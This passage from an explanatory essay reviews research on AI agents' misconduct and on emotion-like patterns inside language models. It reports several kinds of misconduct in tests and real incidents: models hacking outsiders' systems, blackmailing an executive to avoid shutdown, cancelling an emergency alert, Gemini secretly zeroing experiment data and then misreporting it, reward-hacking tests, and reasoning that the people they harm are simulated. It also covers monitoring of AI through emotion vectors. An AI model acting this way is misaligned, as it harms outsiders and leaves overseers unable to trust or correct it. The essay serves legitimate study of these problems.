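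Opus 4.7's mistake was thus different from Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real website in about 69% of replays with the original record. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old only lowered this to 67%. A banner saying that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays Opus 4.7 only read information. A firm note from the operator lowered it to zero. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on whether it had permission, and whether real people would suffer seemed to matter very little unless somebody had forbidden the attack.

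The second model, which was unreleased and about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet, wrongly decided that it was on a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. By contrast, when it was told that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

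The remaining case, from January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It then broke into an outsider's system, trying to give up seven more times along the way. Both cases support OpenAI's decision to reward agents for stopping safely, though agents also need a working way to stop.

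Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for similar cases and found none as severe. That is good evidence that such attacks were rare, at least in Anthropic's own tests and training, though the company relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million records that the first stage flagged.

### Indifference, excuses and training

One could conclude that Mythos 5 is indifferent to the people it might harm, because it kept attacking when it could say that the maintainer would suffer, and it often did not mention the harm at all. Across the models that AISI replayed, the share of attacks that included any explicit reasoning about real harm ranged from 11% to 57%.

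Any comparison with psychopathy is complicated, though, by the fact that Mythos 5 nearly always had an excuse, which a wholly indifferent system would not need. Anthropic ran 150 simulations of an unsolvable hacking test to see how often the model would do something severely harmful. In 76% of the harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that the systems and the people were both real.

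The plain warning in the package case also stopped the original attack, which may show that Mythos 5 had some concern about harm. The model may equally have stopped because the warning made it clear that the attack was useless. Its target was a fictional company, and a package on a live public system outside the exercise might never get there. The model's search for a simulated place to upload the package fits either explanation.

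AISI prefers the term "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's conclusions depend partly on what would let it finish its task. This explains the one-sided mistakes well. But Mythos 5 may not have had a settled belief at all, since its answers changed with the wording of the question and contradicted one another. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words. For 19% of the 234 actions in which the model called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the model was treating it as real. But the tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

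A third possibility is that training improved Mythos 5's answers more than its actions. Developers train models extensively to answer ethical questions well, including whether an attack would hurt a real person. But nobody asks the model that question when it is hundreds of steps into a technical job. Its good conduct in conversation may carry over only partly to such work, as happened with the model that Anthropic had trained to cheat.

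The tasks used in training may have made this worse. Many of them take place on imitation websites, where careless actions hurt nobody. In one, Mythos 5 recognised that paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, but did it anyway because the website was only a sandbox. As with the coin at the end of every level, the model can't learn from such tasks what to do when the usual circumstances change. However, Anthropic found that the model excused reckless or dishonest acts in this way in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, and did so less often as training went on. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

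Anthropic has better evidence about the effect of leaving certain tasks out of training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some tasks that were impossible to do legitimately, where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy and found a version trained without them much more usable, so the company released that one. Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. The copy's score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 scored 4.1. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left the tasks out.

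Training is therefore the best supported of the three explanations. It can also account for the excuses, if training favoured reasoning that ended with a finished task. It is the most hopeful explanation too, because developers can change how they train models. But it means developers cannot learn much about how a model will act by asking it which actions would be wrong.

### Did newer models improve, or notice the test?

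To see how common such attacks are, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios, each giving a model a hacking challenge and a summary of failed attempts to solve it. AISI then recorded whether the model targeted outsiders. Anthropic ran similar simulations of an unsolvable test. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's scenarios, and how often it took at least one severely harmful action in Anthropic's.

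| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not reported |

The two sets of figures differ widely for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, partly because Anthropic counted acts such as faking an identity, while AISI's column covers only the last stage of an attack. The AI system that ran Anthropic's simulations also tried to draw out bad behaviour, so Anthropic warns that its rates are probably too high. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 behaved by far the worst.

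Later Claude models did better, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra attacked more often than its predecessors. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than it looks, because when it held back it mostly cited practical obstacles, as Mythos 5 did, and these will stop fewer models as models become more capable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly said instead that an attack would be harmful or against the rules.

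All these figures can be distorted in either direction by *evaluation awareness*, which is when a model recognises, or says, that it is being tested or is in a simulation. A model that thinks the people are simulated may attack more readily than in real life, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were made up, so its 32% may be too high. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its conduct in only 2% of its runs, and the later Claude models were much more likely to suspect such a test.

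According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models behaved better. Anthropic suspects better training, while AISI says it cannot confidently separate the effects of better training from those of greater awareness.

A rough calculation shows how often Opus 5 would have to suspect a test for suspicion alone to explain its lower attack rate. Mythos 5 attacked in 60% of its runs and suspected a test of its conduct in 2%. If a model never attacks once it suspects such a test, Mythos 5 attacked in about 61% of the runs in which it suspected nothing. If Opus 5 were just as willing to attack, it would have to suspect a test in more than 98% of its runs to bring its overall rate down to 1%. That is possible, especially since a model may notice a test without writing so. But if Opus 5 noticed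 a test in only 90% of its runs, it attacked in 10% of the others, which is a large improvement on Mythos 5 but still far from safe.

Replays of the real incidents help a little, because those records came largely from the real internet and contained fewer signs of a staged test. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to uploading its package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. In replays of the unreleased model's record, however, Opus 5 almost never held back from attacking the neighbouring systems. The newer models seem to be better, though not in every situation. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic for the first time released a model without sending it to AISI, so AISI's outside results for Mythos 5.1 appeared only after its release.

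AISI advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model claims to be in a simulation. Mythos 5 made that claim about a real maintainer, and models sometimes make it during ordinary work. OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of the internal use it examined. Good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised deserves less weight, because nobody knows how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

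## The blackmail tests and the emotion-like states behind them

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on whether AI agents would act against the organisations they worked for, behaviour it called *agentic misalignment*. It placed 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers in fictional companies, with access to company email and a reason to turn on their employers. Several models resorted to blackmail in most runs. Critics replied that the scenario was in effect a thriller and that the models had played the role it gave them. The following year, Anthropic examined the internal activity of one of its models during a version of the same test and found patterns linked to desperation and calm that strongly affected whether the model chose blackmail.

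### An assistant that reads the company's email

In the best-known version, the model learns from the company's email that an executive called Kyle Johnson will shut it down at 5 p.m. that day, and that he is having an affair. According to VentureBeat, Claude wrote to him that if he went ahead, his wife and the board would receive "detailed documentation of your extramarital activities", but if he cancelled the shutdown, the information would stay confidential.

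Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Grok wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "risky and unethical" but still chose it. Like Mythos 5 a year later, it could describe what was wrong with an action and still take it.

The models in this story had two possible motives. Johnson was about to shut them down, and he also stood in the way of the goal the researchers had assigned them. The researchers separated these motives in other versions and found that either was enough to produce serious misbehaviour. In one version, the company planned to replace the model with a newer one that had the same objectives, so their goals did not conflict. Models still turned to blackmail, and some reasoned that "self-preservation is critical". In another, set at a military contractor,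 nobody threatened the model, but the company's new direction conflicted with its assigned goal. All 16 models leaked confidential documents in at least some runs.

Instrumental convergence, the usual explanation of why an AI would resist shutdown, does not easily explain the results of the version in which the successor shared the model's goal. An agent that cares only about its goal should welcome a better model that will pursue the same one. Some models' outputs expressed distrust of the successor's true intentions, which would make their behavior consistent with the explanation. But the models may also have resisted replacement because people and fictional robots fight for survival in the texts they were trained on.

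The researchers also tested a more extreme scenario, in which the executive faces a life-threatening emergency in a server room and the model can cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models cancelled it in at least some runs. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reports that Anthropic itself called this set-up "extremely contrived".

Telling the models not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37% in the case that VentureBeat describes, but did not stop it. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, stressed that they had left out other safeguards, such as a person or program checking what the agent sent. Such a check would probably have caught an email as blatant as Claude's.

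The researchers also had Claude consider whether it was being tested. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. The obvious explanation is that Claude behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, but the researchers did not control what it believed. Claude may also have thought more carefully in some runs, making it both more likely to notice that the story was artificial and less likely to choose blackmail. Both rates are well below 96%, so raising the question may itself have made Claude more cautious.

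### Why the rates fell

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning that it never resorted to blackmail. It is hard to tell how much of the fall from 96% to zero comes from the models behaving better and how much comes from them getting better at recognizing a well-known test.

Models' awareness of being tested clearly plays some part. When Anthropic's researchers wanted to study blackmail in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had to use an earlier, unreleased version, because the final one was so aware of being tested that it never blackmailed anyone. Anthropic had also trained Sonnet 4.5 on similar invented scenarios. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

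Anthropic's changes to its training are better evidence of real improvement. The company first wondered whether faulty rewards were encouraging blackmail. It now thinks the tendency came mostly from the early training on human writing and that later training did too little to remove it. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the training meant to make the model behave well consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools, and this training carried over poorly to an agent with an email account.

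Anthropic then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured misbehaviour in three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. Training the model on examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests lowered the average rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%.

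Anthropic got the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text, using conversations in which a *user* faced a moral dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. This is the most encouraging of these results because the conversations look nothing like the blackmail test, so the model can't have improved just by memorising how to behave in it. But Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself.

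A perfect score on one test also doesn't rule out other kinds of misconduct. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from six developers. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was helping with an experiment that would alter another AI model. According to the company's messages, Gemini had already objected that this would stop the other model from withdrawing its consent, and the project leader had overruled it. In the run the researchers describe in detail, Gemini secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted this only when the project leader asked precise questions.

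Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid it in 11. The other 11 models hid an intervention in one of 220 runs, though most of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. A different scenario might have led a different model to behave this way.

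### Chimps, actors and invented companies

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimp called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of linguistic creativity. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded and counted the signs his own chimp, Nim, made, and found that trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Summerfield and colleagues think that studies of AI misconduct make similar mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting proper comparisons, and describing models in language suited to human minds.

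They object that the blackmail test closed off other ways of reaching the goal, put the model under strong pressure, and left a convenient secret for it to find. The study's supplementary material acknowledges this. Anthropic also said that it had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that a real workplace would usually offer more options, such as raising the matter with someone.

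For this reason, the 96% figure cannot be read as a forecast. How often blackmail happens depends both on how often the circumstances for it arise and on what a model does in them. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI assistant faces both a threat of shutdown and a compromising secret on one working day in a million. If it resorts to blackmail 96% of the time in that situation, it will do so about once in a million days. Ten million such assistants would do it about ten times a day. The test measured only how often models resort to blackmail in such a situation, and nobody has measured how often the situation arises.

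Summerfield and colleagues also argue that a menacing story can make an ordinary result look sinister. A model told both to finish its work at all costs and to shut itself down may waver between the two instructions. They suggest comparing this with a model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better. If that model wavered just as much, nobody would see a threat to humanity. This criticism applies less to the blackmail study than to some others, because that study compared several versions of its story. Leaking documents or threatening an executive also goes beyond wavering between instructions.

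Their objection about role-play is more fundamental. A good actor can play a gangster who breaks people's legs, and can improvise new scenes in the part, but we can't infer from this how the actor behaves at home. Language models can also play many characters. A model given a story in which a computer faces shutdown and an executive is having an affair may just be continuing the story when it writes a blackmail threat.

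Claude blackmailed about eight times less often in the runs where it said it was in a test than in those where it said the situation was real. If it had played along because it recognised the story as fiction, one would expect the opposite. This counts against the simplest form of the role-play objection, but not against a subtler one. The model could be playing an AI that *believes* its situation is real, and saying so would then be part of the role. It is hard to see what Claude could write to settle the matter, since anything it wrote could also be part of the role.

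The subtler form is also less comforting, because an agent that is only playing a character still runs commands on real computers, and its threatening email arrives whether or not there is a sincere wish behind it. Safety depends on how closely a real situation must resemble the story before the model starts behaving like the character.

Events in 2026 suggest that a real situation need not closely resemble the blackmail tests for an AI agent to attempt coercion. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reverse the decision. Nobody had staged this as a test. Later, in an incident at Summerfield's institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure another maintainer. These two cases show that agents attempt coercion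 outside fictional scenarios written by researchers, but not how common it is.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to calling models "willing" to do harm when behaviour is the only evidence. The next study examined whether a word like "desperate" corresponds to anything measurable inside the network.

### Finding a direction for desperation

A network's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for the patterns in these numbers that go with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's researchers had searched GPT-4o for a villainous character in a similar way.

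The researchers had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 per emotion and more than 200,000 in all. They banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what characters did, said and thought. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should have been clear. For each emotion, they averaged this activity and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text. They called the resulting direction in the network's activity an *emotion vector*.

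Suppose, for example, that the network's activity consisted of only two numbers, which average (6, 3) over the "desperate" stories and (4, 3) over all the stories. The difference is (2, 0), so the "desperate" direction lies along the first number. A text that produces (9, 1) is high in "desperate", and one that produces (4, 8) is not.

To *steer* the model, the researchers add a multiple of the vector to the model's activity as it runs. They express the steering strength as a fraction of the activity's usual size. If that size is 10, steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 adds 0.5 to the first number, turning (4, 8) into (4.5, 8). Steering away from "desperate" at the same strength subtracts 0.5.

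A pattern found in invented stories might only reflect how Claude writes stories, so Sofroniew and colleagues checked it in other ways. In a large collection of other documents, the vectors were most active on passages that expressed the matching emotion. They also responded to situations that named no emotion, such as a message from someone who had just been given an eviction notice. In another check, a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changes between versions. As the dose rises to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector becomes more active and the "calm" vector less so. The wording stays almost the same, so the vectors must be responding to what the number means.

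The vectors also affect what the model prefers. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, the score used to rank chess players. Steering towards "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

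### Turning desperation up and down

The researchers then returned to the email test, using the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. The "desperate" vector was only weakly active while the model read routine messages. It rose sharply when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep his affair private, so at that point it was tracking the executive's desperation. Later it rose as the model worked out that it had seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then fell when the model went back to ordinary email.

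This could have been a side effect, so the researchers steered the model in a version of the story where a new AI system was about to replace it.

| Change to the model's activity (strength 0.05) | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

These effects are very large for a push of 5%. In one run with less "calm", the model wrote, "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." Subtracting some "desperate" stopped the blackmail altogether, which suggests that the model's ordinary level of "desperate" was contributing to it. That inference is uncertain, because subtracting a vector can also push the activity below any level that would occur naturally. Sofroniew and colleagues say that many other patterns must be involved.

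Steering towards "angry" had a different effect. A strength of about 0.025 produced the most blackmail, and stronger steering produced less. At a strength of 0.1, the model wrote in such a rage that it told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat. Very strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. The lower blackmail rate therefore did not mean that the model's behavior had improved.

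Reducing the "nervous" state also increased blackmail. The model became confident and expressed few moral doubts, whereas without this change it usually worried about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead. Increasing either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect can't simply be that pleasant emotions improve the model's behavior and unpleasant ones worsen it.

### Cheating in a composed voice

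The same vectors affected reward hacking. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no program could pass without cheating. The model cheated about 5% of the time with the "desperate" vector turned down as far as they tried, and about 70% of the time with it turned up equally far. With the "calm" vector, cheating fell from about 65% when the vector was turned down to about 10% when it was turned up.

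In one task, the model had to write a program that added up a list of numbers within a ten-thousandth of a second. The fastest honest method took about five times that long on a list of 100,000 numbers. But the test lists were all evenly spaced, like 1, 2, 3, and a simple formula gives the sum of such a list almost instantly. The model could cheat by using this formula, which would pass the tests but give wrong answers on other lists. Without steering, it cheated in 30% of its attempts. At a strength of 0.05, steering toward "desperate" or away from "calm" raised this to 100%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

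With less "calm", the model's agitation was easy to see. It wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and wondered whether it was supposed to cheat. With more "desperate", it wrote like a competent engineer, calling the formula a "key insight" and producing a program that checked only ten places in a list before assuming the rest was evenly spaced. A person or program checking the chain of thought for signs of pressure would have found none, although pressure of some kind had made the model cheat.

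This is direct evidence that a chain of thought can leave out something that strongly affected what an agent did. There were only hints of this in earlier cases.

### Not emotionless, and not simply kinder

The steering results show that, in at least one language model, patterns that correspond to human emotions help determine whether the model threatens someone. The model acquired these patterns largely by learning to predict human writing. It is therefore too simple to picture this model as pure calculation, as people on both sides of the argument about AI often picture AI in general. Some of them find the idea of a machine without feelings frightening because it would have no pity, while others are reassured that it would have no anger or fear of death.

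Sofroniew and colleagues call these *functional emotions*, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on people under the influence of an emotion. They insist this doesn't show that the model feels anything, and their results give good reasons for caution. The vectors mostly follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user, a character in a story and Claude itself. The model also has no racing heart or stress hormones. The Luo Lab at Stanford considers it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

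Critics on social media nonetheless accused Anthropic of treating a program like a person, as The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports. Anthropic answers that "desperate" here refers to a specific pattern that researchers can measure and change. That is a fair defence of using the word as a label, but the label alone isn't a good reason to pity the model or trust it.

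The study also changes the role-play objection. Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors come from the machinery for imitating characters. But the model does all its work by playing a character, the helpful assistant, so this machinery affects what it does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) compares the model to a method actor, who gets inside a character's head to play the part. Summerfield and colleagues had used an actor to argue that we can learn little about a performer from the performance. Even if both comparisons are apt, the practical worry remains, because the performance still reaches the user.

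Emotion-like states, even pleasant ones, can make a model's conduct worse as well as better. When users made dubious claims, steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more likely to flatter them, while steering it away from these states made it harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely explained coincidence and suggested ways to test the belief. When steered towards "loving", it told the user not to fear their "gift". Making an AI warmer would therefore not automatically make it safer, which matters for any proposal to build care into these systems.

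Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, describes how an early version sometimes took destructive steps that users had not authorised, such as deleting files or overwriting a colleague's work. Researchers took real records, cut them off just before such a step, steered the model with emotion vectors and let it continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model stop to think less often and made destruction more likely. "Frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effects. Anthropic suspects that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to pause and notice the risk.

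This is compatible with the blackmail results, where calm made blackmail less likely. To blackmail someone in the email test, the model had to talk itself into an extreme plan under pressure, whereas to delete something carelessly it only had to carry on without stopping. Taking away nervousness also made Sonnet 4.5 more ruthless in the blackmail tests, which fits the Mythos Preview findings. There may be no single emotional setting that makes a model safe at every task.

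### Emotion, or just the situation?

The cosmologist Hiranya Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts* that the vectors may instead track the kind of situation the model is in. People use the language of desperation to describe being trapped with few options, so a pattern for "few options left" would show up in stories about desperate characters. On this view, the model's representation of its situation drives the cheating, and "desperate" describes only the part of that representation that resembles a human emotion.

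Peiris notes that "paranoia" is an emotion and "perfectionist" is a character trait, yet steering towards either made Mythos Preview more careful. That makes sense if both led it to act as if it were in a situation that calls for caution. The System Card also describes a task in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. Activity in its "desperate" vector rose as it failed and dropped when it settled for a trivial case. Activity in the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors then rose while it presented a final proof that was wrong. Peiris thinks satisfaction with a wrong proof is odd if the vectors are emotions but natural if they track the situation of presenting finished work.

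This last argument is weak, since people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong. The calm tone of the "desperate" cheating, which Peiris uses as evidence, doesn't count for much either, because a desperate person can keep a steady voice. The point about perfectionism is better, because the steering experiments show that moving the activity in a certain direction changes behaviour, but they can't show that the researchers named that direction correctly. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that details of the stories may have affected their vectors.

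The choice between these explanations matters in practice because Anthropic has suggested using the vectors as an alarm that could call in a human reviewer if "desperate" or "panicked" activity spiked. Such an alarm would have had plenty of time to go off in one Mythos Preview run, in which a broken tool returned nothing 847 times in a row and "desperate" activity built up gradually as the model tried stranger and stranger workarounds. It could also catch the composed cheating that leaves no trace in the text. Sofroniew and colleagues warn against punishing models in training for showing negative emotion, which could teach them to hide the emotion, just as penalties for cheating could teach them to hide the cheating.

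If Peiris is right, though, the alarm would miss some of the most serious misconduct. Early versions of Mythos Preview occasionally broke a rule and then covered it up. Anthropic studied those cases with other tools and found activity related to concealment and strategic manipulation, but did not report how active the emotion vectors were. Peiris proposes running the vectors on the same records. If they stay flat while the concealment patterns are active, a model can deceive its users without setting off an emotion alarm.

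## Psychopathy, indifference and the proposal to give AI maternal instincts

Emotion-like states helped push an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 towards blackmail, so an AI without emotions might seem safer. Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a well-known argument of this kind in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They wrote that intelligence is the ability to use knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and that it doesn't supply the goal. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our often violent primate ancestors rise in their groups. AI systems never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct, so they didn't need to develop that instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with it.

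Other intelligent animals fit this account. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. LeCun and Zador suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly argues that stories about machines conquering people project the ambitions of aggressive men onto intelligence.

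This argument is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and craves power. Like the paperclip story, it assumes that intelligence can serve almost any goal. LeCun and Zador find that reassuring because they expect people to choose the goals. An article by Human Progress likewise says that properly designed AI systems have conditional goals under outside control. But training can instil a goal that nobody chose, as it did in the example of the moved coin, and a system with such a goal may have reason to resist people even if it has no instinct to do so.

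### No hatred, and no concern either

In a passage quoted by The Next Web (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered LeCun with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. Russell says the best plan for getting the coffee must include pressing the button, although the robot has "no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

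Suppose the coffee is worth 100 points and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off. Leaving the person alone earns 99 points on average, and pressing the button earns 100. If the designers deduct 5 points for harming someone, pressing earns only 95, so the robot leaves the person alone. But if the coffee later becomes worth 1,000 points, leaving the person alone earns 990 on average and pressing earns 995, so the robot presses the button. Russell's conclusion therefore holds only if the penalty for harm is smaller than the robot's gain from it, and his version has no penalty.

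Edge's *Caring Machines*, an essay by a contributor with a background in brain science, goes further than LeCun and Zador and suggests that a machine without feelings would do nothing. It describes a patient, Elliott, who kept his memory and reasoning after an injury to the front of his brain but lost the emotions that had guided his choices, and then struggled even to decide what to have for lunch. The comparison does not apply to AI agents. OpenAI's agents chose one step after another as they attacked Hugging Face for days, and whether they felt anything made no practical difference to Hugging Face.

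There is less evidence that today's models have an instinct for survival than some reports suggest. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) re-examines a test that Hinton had summed up as "They want to survive like we do." The researchers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, and the email announcing its shutdown also explained how it might copy itself to another server. When the magazine asked Hinton about this, he instead argued that an intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals would work out that it needed to survive. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, does not depend on AI having evolved.

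People don't usually rely on one another's lack of malice. Someone who could steal a bag from a sleeping passenger on a train normally has nothing against the passenger and would do it for the money. The bag is usually safe because most people would feel bad about the owner's loss, think stealing it was wrong, or fear getting caught. If a machine has neither malice nor concern, only the risk of getting caught is left to deter it.

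Some writers hope that fear of punishment will restrain AI. Shermer (2017), in *Apocalypse AI*, quotes the view that an AI which wants anything will have to live with rewards and punishments, including punishments from people. But punishment only deters a system that expects people to catch it. Crable points out in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that threatening an AI with shutdown could simply give it a reason to evade detection.

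### What psychopathy research adds

*Psychopathy* is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. Writers on AI often call it sociopathy. Researchers generally find that people with psychopathy have largely intact cognitive empathy but reduced affective empathy. They can tell that someone is frightened, but it bothers them less than it would bother most people.

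In a brain-scanning study published in 2013, Harma Meffert, Valeria Gazzola and colleagues showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 people without it films of hands touching lovingly, painfully or dismissively. When the participants simply watched, brain regions involved in having such experiences oneself responded less strongly in the offenders than in the comparison group. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to try to feel with the people in the films. The offenders seem to have been able to respond to other people's feelings but did so less without prompting.

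This was a small study, and brain activity is not the same as concern. A person can imagine someone's pain on request and still not mind causing it. Researchers also dispute how normal cognitive empathy is in people with psychopathy. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers reported in 2018 that prisoners with strong psychopathic traits could take another person's viewpoint when asked to, but did so less automatically than other prisoners.

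Claude Mythos 5 similarly recognised the harm to the maintainer when asked, but attacked anyway. The behaviour is similar, but nobody knows whether the causes have anything in common.

Language models are very good at the cognitive part of empathy. In a 2025 study, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models. The models averaged 81% correct answers, while people had averaged 56%. A typical question describes a situation and asks what someone in it probably feels, or which response would help most. A high score shows cognitive empathy and some knowledge of how to handle feelings. Someone who wanted to manipulate the person in the question would need the same knowledge.

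*Tool or Companion?*, a 2026 article on the psychological risks of chatbots, distinguishes a further component of empathy, *empathic concern*, the motivation to help. It can come from sharing someone's feeling or just from understanding it. This component matters most for safety, and a multiple-choice test doesn't measure it.

Crable's suggestion that AI agents are sociopathic by nature because they feel nothing goes too far. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, a paper on the scope and influence of this comparison, observes that psychopathy leaves intact the ability to choose effective means to an end. But psychopathy usually also involves impulsiveness and a good deal of selfish desire, and lacking empathy doesn't give a machine either of those. Crable notes that the machine could be worse in one respect, because a human sociopath at least fears for himself.

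The psychologist Roshni Lulla has tested how easily chatbots take on the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. Crable reports that they needed only a little prompting and often went beyond what she had asked for. Prompts for an unusually caring character mostly produced a neutral one. That may be a limit of prompting, because OpenAI broadly improved a model's conduct by training it on traits such as honesty and fairness.

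### Good conduct with little empathy

A safe AI may not need affective empathy. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them, because it focuses our attention on one person, often someone attractive or similar to us, and makes us overlook everyone else. He cites an experiment about a sick girl called Sheri Summers, who was waiting for treatment behind children in greater need. People who had first imagined how she felt tended to move her up the list at the other children's expense. Bloom prefers "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare and reasoning about how to improve it.

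Low empathy is also a poor predictor of aggression. David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson combined many studies in 2014 and found that differences in empathy accounted for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. The neuroscientist James Fallon, who studied the brains of murderers, found that his own scan looked like those of the psychopaths among them, though he had a family, a career and no history of violence. One scan proves little, but many people who are not easily moved by others' feelings behave well.

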